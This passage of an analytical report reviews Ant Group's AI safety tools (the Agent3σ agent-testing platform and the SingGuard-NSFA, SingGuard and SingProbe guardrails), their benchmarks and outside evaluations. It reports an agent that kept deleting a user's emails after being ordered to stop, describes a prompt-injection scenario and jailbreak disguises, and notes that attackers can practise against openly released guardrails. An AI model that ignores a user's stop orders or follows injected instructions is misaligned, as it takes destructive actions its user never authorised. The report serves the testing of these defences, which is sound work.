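One reply is that Ant wrote the papers with Tsinghua, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the police ministry's Third Research Institute, among others, and none of these three has an obvious reason to flatter a vendor. AntTech's *Large Model Industry Trustworthy Application Framework Research Report* (2024) describes a further report, produced by CAICT and Ant in September 2024, on using large models in fields such as finance and medicine, again with practical cases. These institutions presumably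 found the cases credible enough to put their names beside them, which should give the cases some weight.

A co-author can review a chapter on Zhixiaobao, or write a different chapter, without testing the assistant. The white paper on assessment reviews nearly 20 models, including GPT and LLaMA, and describes two ways to examine a model, measuring it with metrics and attacking it. AntTech reports no result from either method for Zhixiaobao.

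Joint papers of this kind are also routine in China. Alibaba Cloud wrote its own report on large-model safety, *大模型安全研究报告* (2024), with CAICT and more than 30 other organisations. CAICT's name is on both Ant's and Alibaba's reports, so even if it counted as an endorsement of each company's product, it would not help a hospital choose between them.

CAICT could measure Tianjian's effect by running a sample of its safety benchmark on Zhixiaobao with Tianjian switched on and then off, adding ordinary questions to count wrongful refusals. The benchmark, launched in April 2024, had more than 500,000 test inputs and over 80 attack templates. No results from such a comparison seem to be public. CAICT's December 2024 review of companies' safety tools gave examples from Baidu, Alibaba, SenseTime and Microsoft but did not mention Yitianjian, although it included the WDTA testing method that Ant's researchers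 led. The omission says little about Yitianjian's quality. If anything, it suggests that CAICT was not promoting Ant's product, even though the two had written reports together.

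## Testing and protection for AI agents, 2025 to 2026

In 2026 Ant's AI Security Lab released several safety tools, most of them for AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools, accounts or other software. Ant does not seem to have said publicly how the lab's tools relate to Yitianjian. Ant Group (2026) did not mention Yitianjian when it announced the agent guardrail SingGuard-NSFA in July, though it did mention both the lab's earlier security audits of the open-source agent framework OpenClaw and the OpenClaw plugin ClawAegis, which it had released with Tsinghua University in April.

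However, the new tools do the same two jobs as Yitianjian. Agent3σ tests AI systems, as Yijian does, while SingGuard-NSFA, SingGuard and SingProbe screen requests and answers, as Tianjian does. The SingGuard-NSFA team also lists a Weiqiang Wang among its supervisors, presumably the Wang Weiqiang who presented Yijian and Tianjian in 2023. This suggests that the new tools succeed Yitianjian, but Ant may run them alongside it. SingProbe's scores can't be taken as Tianjian's, because Tianjian's models may be quite different.

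Ant was already working on agents before these releases. In July 2025 it took part in a CAICT forum in Shanghai that presented a report on agents in phones and other devices. According to AntTech's *Securing AI Agents on Devices by 2025*, the report proposed protection for single agents, connections between agents, and the devices.

### When the harm is in an action

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can do harm even if everything it writes is acceptable, because it also takes actions. IT168's *智能体进了业务，安全如何跟上？* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and told it to do nothing without her approval. The agent began deleting emails in bulk and kept going after she repeatedly ordered it to stop. She had to run to her computer to end the process.

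A content filter would probably have found nothing wrong, because a command to delete 200 emails contains no forbidden words. Whether the command does harm depends on what the user authorised, which the command itself doesn't show.

Payments raise the same problem. Chen Liang, chief technology officer of Ant's security business, told reporters in September 2026 that a user may be absent when an agent completes a purchase, and that the agent has broader permission than a traditional automatic payment does. According to 财经网's *蚂蚁大安全CTO陈亮：智能体商业规模化落地时，安全需要解决的核心问题是信任* (2026), he wants new checks on the user's identity, the limits of the permission and whether the transaction matches what the user intended. That month Ant launched APASS, a service that registers agents and verifies whom they represent and what they may do. Ant International, the overseas payments business, has a separate AI security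 offering, AI SHIELD.

Agents also read material that their users didn't write. A web page or email may contain a prompt injection, which is hidden text meant to give the agent new instructions. Checking the user's request won't catch this, because the request itself is harmless. It's also more important to catch problems before an agent acts, since a company can withdraw a bad answer but may be unable to recover a payment or a deleted file.

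### Agent3σ

Ant worked with Tsinghua, Peking, Zhejiang, Nanjing and Hangzhou Dianzi universities to build Agent3σ, an open-source platform for testing OpenClaw-type agents. AntTech's *Ant Group and Five Universities Unveil Agent3σ* is undated, but the models it covers suggest that it dates from 2026. The platform sorts risks into seven groups: damage to the local machine, data leaks, lasting corruption of the agent's memory or settings, excessive permissions, network attacks, use for fraud or other illegal business, and unsafe financial transactions.

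Testing has three levels. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to send the user's private email elsewhere. At the first level, Sweep, the tester gives the model the text of the page and checks whether it recognises the danger. At the second, Stage, the agent works with a simulated browser and mailbox, so the tester can follow the attack step by step. At the third, Canary, the tester puts up a real page, connects real tools and checks whether the agent actually sends the email. Sweep needs few enough resources to screen many models during training, while Canary is closest to real use.

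The platform reports an attack success rate, a score for recognising and refusing risky tasks, the completion rate for normal tasks, and an average that combines safety with usefulness. The completion rate shows when an agent stays safe by doing nothing, which the WDTA method of 2024 could not detect.

AntTech describes the first results without giving figures. Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, performed steadily at all three levels, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus did well in the simulated and real environments. Some other models were adequate on static samples but noticeably worse once they had tools to use. The test that Chinese providers must pass before launch also uses fixed questions, so if this finding is correct, a model could pass that test and still be unsafe as an agent.

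### SingGuard-NSFA and SingGuard

SingGuard-NSFA is a guardrail that inspects a request before an agent acts on it, then inspects the agent's response as a second line of defence. NSFA stands for "Not Secure For Agents". Ant released the guardrail in four sizes, with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters.

*SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi, Liao and colleagues, 2026) divides the threats into 7 categories, 28 subcategories and 185 scenarios. The scheme is based on three classic aims of computer security: keeping secrets, preventing unauthorised changes and keeping a service available. Stealing a password violates the first aim, tricking an agent into running a destructive command violates the second, and setting off endless computation violates the third. The scheme does not cover pornography or violence, so a company would need another filter for most of the content that Chinese regulators restrict.

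To train the guardrail, the team had 74 open models write pairs of examples, one risky and one harmless but similarly worded. The pairs make the guardrail less likely to flag text just because it contains suspicious words. Other models then checked the labels, and a translation model extended the set from English to 132 other languages.

The guardrail can either write out its reasoning, which takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds and suits later review, or give only risk scores, which takes 45 to 57 milliseconds. The fast mode adds a small classifier for each risk category to the finished model, so a company can cover a new risk by training one more classifier, without retraining everything else.

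The team compared SingGuard-NSFA with ten other guardrails on three tests. The table shows F1 scores for the reasoning mode. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are risky) with recall (the share of risky items the guardrail flags), and a perfect score is 100.

| Test | Samples | 0.8B model | 9B model | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests written for the test | 63,431 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 84.8 |
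| Agent responses written for the test | 29,972 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 91.3 |
| Requests adapted from five public test sets | 3,435 | 88.6 | 91.3 | 84.7 |

In fast mode the 9B model scores within 0.6 points of these figures.

The third test is the most informative because its material comes from outside Ant. In reasoning mode, the 9B model wrongly flags about 4 percent of the harmless requests among Ant's own and about 33 percent of those among the adapted ones, as calculated from the precision and recall that Li and colleagues report. It would presumably flag far fewer harmless requests from ordinary customers, since the adapted requests come from collections of attacks and even the harmless ones probably look suspicious. Still, a guardrail that flagged every request in this test would score 80.5, so 91.3 is less impressive than it sounds. The best rival, which scores 84.7, wrongly flags nearly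 three quarters of the harmless requests.

Part of Ant's lead probably comes from training on its own definition of risk. Llama Guard 3, an older guardrail from Meta, scored 67.7 on the first test by itself and 85.2 after the team added classifiers trained on its own data. None of the ten rivals scored that high without added classifiers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be inflated, because the same team wrote the categories, the training data and two of the three tests.

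SingGuard-NSFA checks only text, one message at a time, so it can't detect a harmful plan spread over several harmless-looking steps. It covers six of the ten threats on a widely used list of agent risks from OWASP, a software security organisation. In a case like Yue's, it would assess the agent's response without access to her request to approve every action.

Ant Group said in July that it already used "these advancements" in Alipay AI Pay and its health app AQ. The phrase refers to the lab's work in general, so it is unclear which tool checks payments or whether Ant uses the same version it released.

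The companion model family, SingGuard, handles images as well as text. Ant describes it as "policy-adaptive", which presumably means an operator can give it different rules for different services. It is meant to protect privacy and intellectual property and to stop illegal or dangerous material, including child sexual abuse images and content that encourages self-harm. It is therefore closer than SingGuard-NSFA to Tianjian's original content-screening work.

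### SingProbe

SingProbe, which Ant released in September 2026, scores an answer while the model is still writing it. It uses numbers that the model has already computed, whereas an external filter has to read the text again. A large model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its layers produce long lists of numbers, called hidden states, that represent information the model has extracted from the text so far. SingProbe takes hidden states from three layers, near the beginning, middle and end of the model, and a small network turns them into ten scores, which change with every token. Eight scores concern the user's intent, one the safety of the answer and one the risk of invented facts.

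Each model needs its own probe because hidden states differ from model to model. Ant supplied probes for 29 open models, including versions of Ling, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. A client that only calls another company's model over the internet normally can't see the hidden states, so it would still need an external filter.

Training a probe is hard because most safety data label whole answers, rather than individual tokens, as safe or unsafe. If every token in an unsafe answer counted as unsafe, the probe would learn to flag harmless opening sentences. Ant's method gives more weight to the tokens the probe scores as riskiest, but only once its scores have begun to differ clearly.

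According to Ant's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), the probe lengthened the delay between tokens by 0.18 to 0.45 percent on Ling-3.0-flash, with 1 to 32 requests running at once. When it also examined the user's request, the first token took roughly 1 to 2 percent longer to appear. The next table gives the main results on the same model. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a bad case gets a higher risk score than a good one, so guessing would give 50.

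| Task | Measure | SingProbe | Best published rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting risky requests | F1 | 86.7 | 87.1 |
| Spotting unsafe answers | F1 | 87.3 | 86.0 |
| Locating the unsafe part (SingStreamBench) | AUC | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| Spotting invented facts in existing answers | AUC | 80.1 | 80.0 |
| Spotting invented facts in the model's own new answers | AUC | 72.7 | 65.5 |

SingProbe matched the best rival at detecting invented facts when both judged existing answers. It beat the rival when Ling wrote new answers, but it still ranked a correct answer as riskier than a false one more than a quarter of the time. For unsafe answers, Ant also rebuilt a probe designed by Anthropic and trained it on the same data as SingProbe. That probe scored 86.5, about half a point above the best external filter, so more than half of SingProbe's small lead over that filter seems to come from its own training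 method. The rest probably comes from reading hidden states and from Ant's data.

SingStreamBench, Ant's test for guardrails that check an answer as the model writes it, has 210 manually checked samples and a larger version with 2,428. Its makers split each answer into sentences and marked where the text first became unsafe. A good guardrail gives low scores before that point and high scores after it. Some samples are designed to cause mistakes, such as a dangerous question followed by a proper refusal, which the guardrail should not flag, or a long harmless introduction before the unsafe part. *Kelp* (2025) had introduced a test of this kind for both text and images a year earlier.

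SingProbe can sometimes give a warning before anything unsafe appears. Ant's researchers took 500 requests, each with a harmless opening to its answer, and had Ling finish each answer eight times. About 2 percent of the continuations were unsafe in the group of openings SingProbe scored lowest, compared with 43 percent in the group it scored highest. Stopping every answer in the highest-scoring group would therefore cut off more safe answers than unsafe ones.

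Ant also tried a medical version, SingProbe-Med, which steers a model away from likely errors when the risk scores rise. 智东西 reported that it corrected 25 percent of wrong answers, but the figure in *SingProbe Technical Report* includes answers that changed from wrong to "uncertain". Only 12.6 percent became safe, and 1.8 percent of previously safe answers got worse.

### Tests by outsiders

Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), of the University of California San Diego, tested SingProbe themselves in *Run One, Get Two*. They used the version for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and their F1 scores were within 0.9 points of Ant's published scores on seven of nine entries. This is good evidence that Ant reported those scores honestly.

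The researchers also compared SingProbe with other guardrails. They set each one to flag at most 5 percent of safe answers in a calibration set, then tested it on 813 unsafe answers. SingProbe caught 71.8 percent of these, while Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate guard model from Alibaba, caught 84.7 percent. But SingProbe increased the delay per token by only 1.2 to 1.7 percent, compared with 84 to 89 percent for the Alibaba model. It also raised fewer false alarms on another set of safe answers, 4.8 percent compared with 8.6 percent.

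SingProbe clearly led on SingStreamBench, reversing the order. Zibakhsh and colleagues point out that the same AI model marked the unsafe passages in both that benchmark and SingProbe's training data. But the 813 unsafe answers came from a test set that Alibaba's team published with Qwen3Guard. Each product therefore did best on its own maker's test, which is a good reason to distrust both rankings.

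The San Diego team was also promoting its own method, which caught 83.6 percent and added less than 4 percent delay. The study's results may not apply to Ling-3.0-flash, since Ant found that SingProbe works better on stronger models. I read the study as showing that SingProbe adds very little overhead and is reasonably accurate, and that a separate guard may catch noticeably more when the underlying model is small.

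Guardrails can be much less accurate on unfamiliar prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails, none of them from Ant. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0 percent on prompts from public collections to 33.8 percent on prompts Young wrote for the study. An IBM model had the smallest drop, 6.5 points. There were only 145 new prompts and they may have been harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the guardrails had trained on the public ones. It still matters to buyers, because attackers can write new prompts too.

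*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 guardrails, again with none from Ant. Most were best at judging requests and worst at judging the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Qwen3Guard-8B, for example, scored 88.4 on requests, 83.6 on final answers and 75.7 on reasoning. This weakness matters for agents, which often plan their actions in such reasoning.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven automated safety judges in Chinese, using disguised requests and the answers to them. No judge was best on every measure, and those that caught more unsafe answers also tended to wrongly flag more safe answers. Acrostics, one of the disguises in the WDTA document, made all seven miss more unsafe content. Of these four studies, only the one from San Diego clearly includes an Ant guardrail. No outside test of SingGuard-NSFA or Agent3σ seems to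 be public.

### What open release makes possible

The San Diego study appeared about two months after Ant released SingProbe, and the researchers needed no help from Ant. Anyone with suitable hardware can also test SingGuard-NSFA independently. A hospital could run either guardrail on its own patients' questions, count the wrongful refusals, and choose a limit that suits it. A researcher could write new prompts, as Young did, and see how far the scores fall. Outsiders could do none of this with Tianjian unless Ant gave them access.

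Ant has not released SingProbe's training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether it included test questions or close copies of them. Outsiders also cannot see which limits and additional filters Ant uses in Alipay, so a downloaded guardrail with a poor score might be part of a service that works well, and the reverse is also possible.

Openness also helps attackers. They can practise against a downloaded guardrail for as long as they like without any company noticing, then try what worked on a service that uses it. Ant could reduce that risk by running a modified version in its own products, but customers would then learn less about their own protection from outside tests of the public version.
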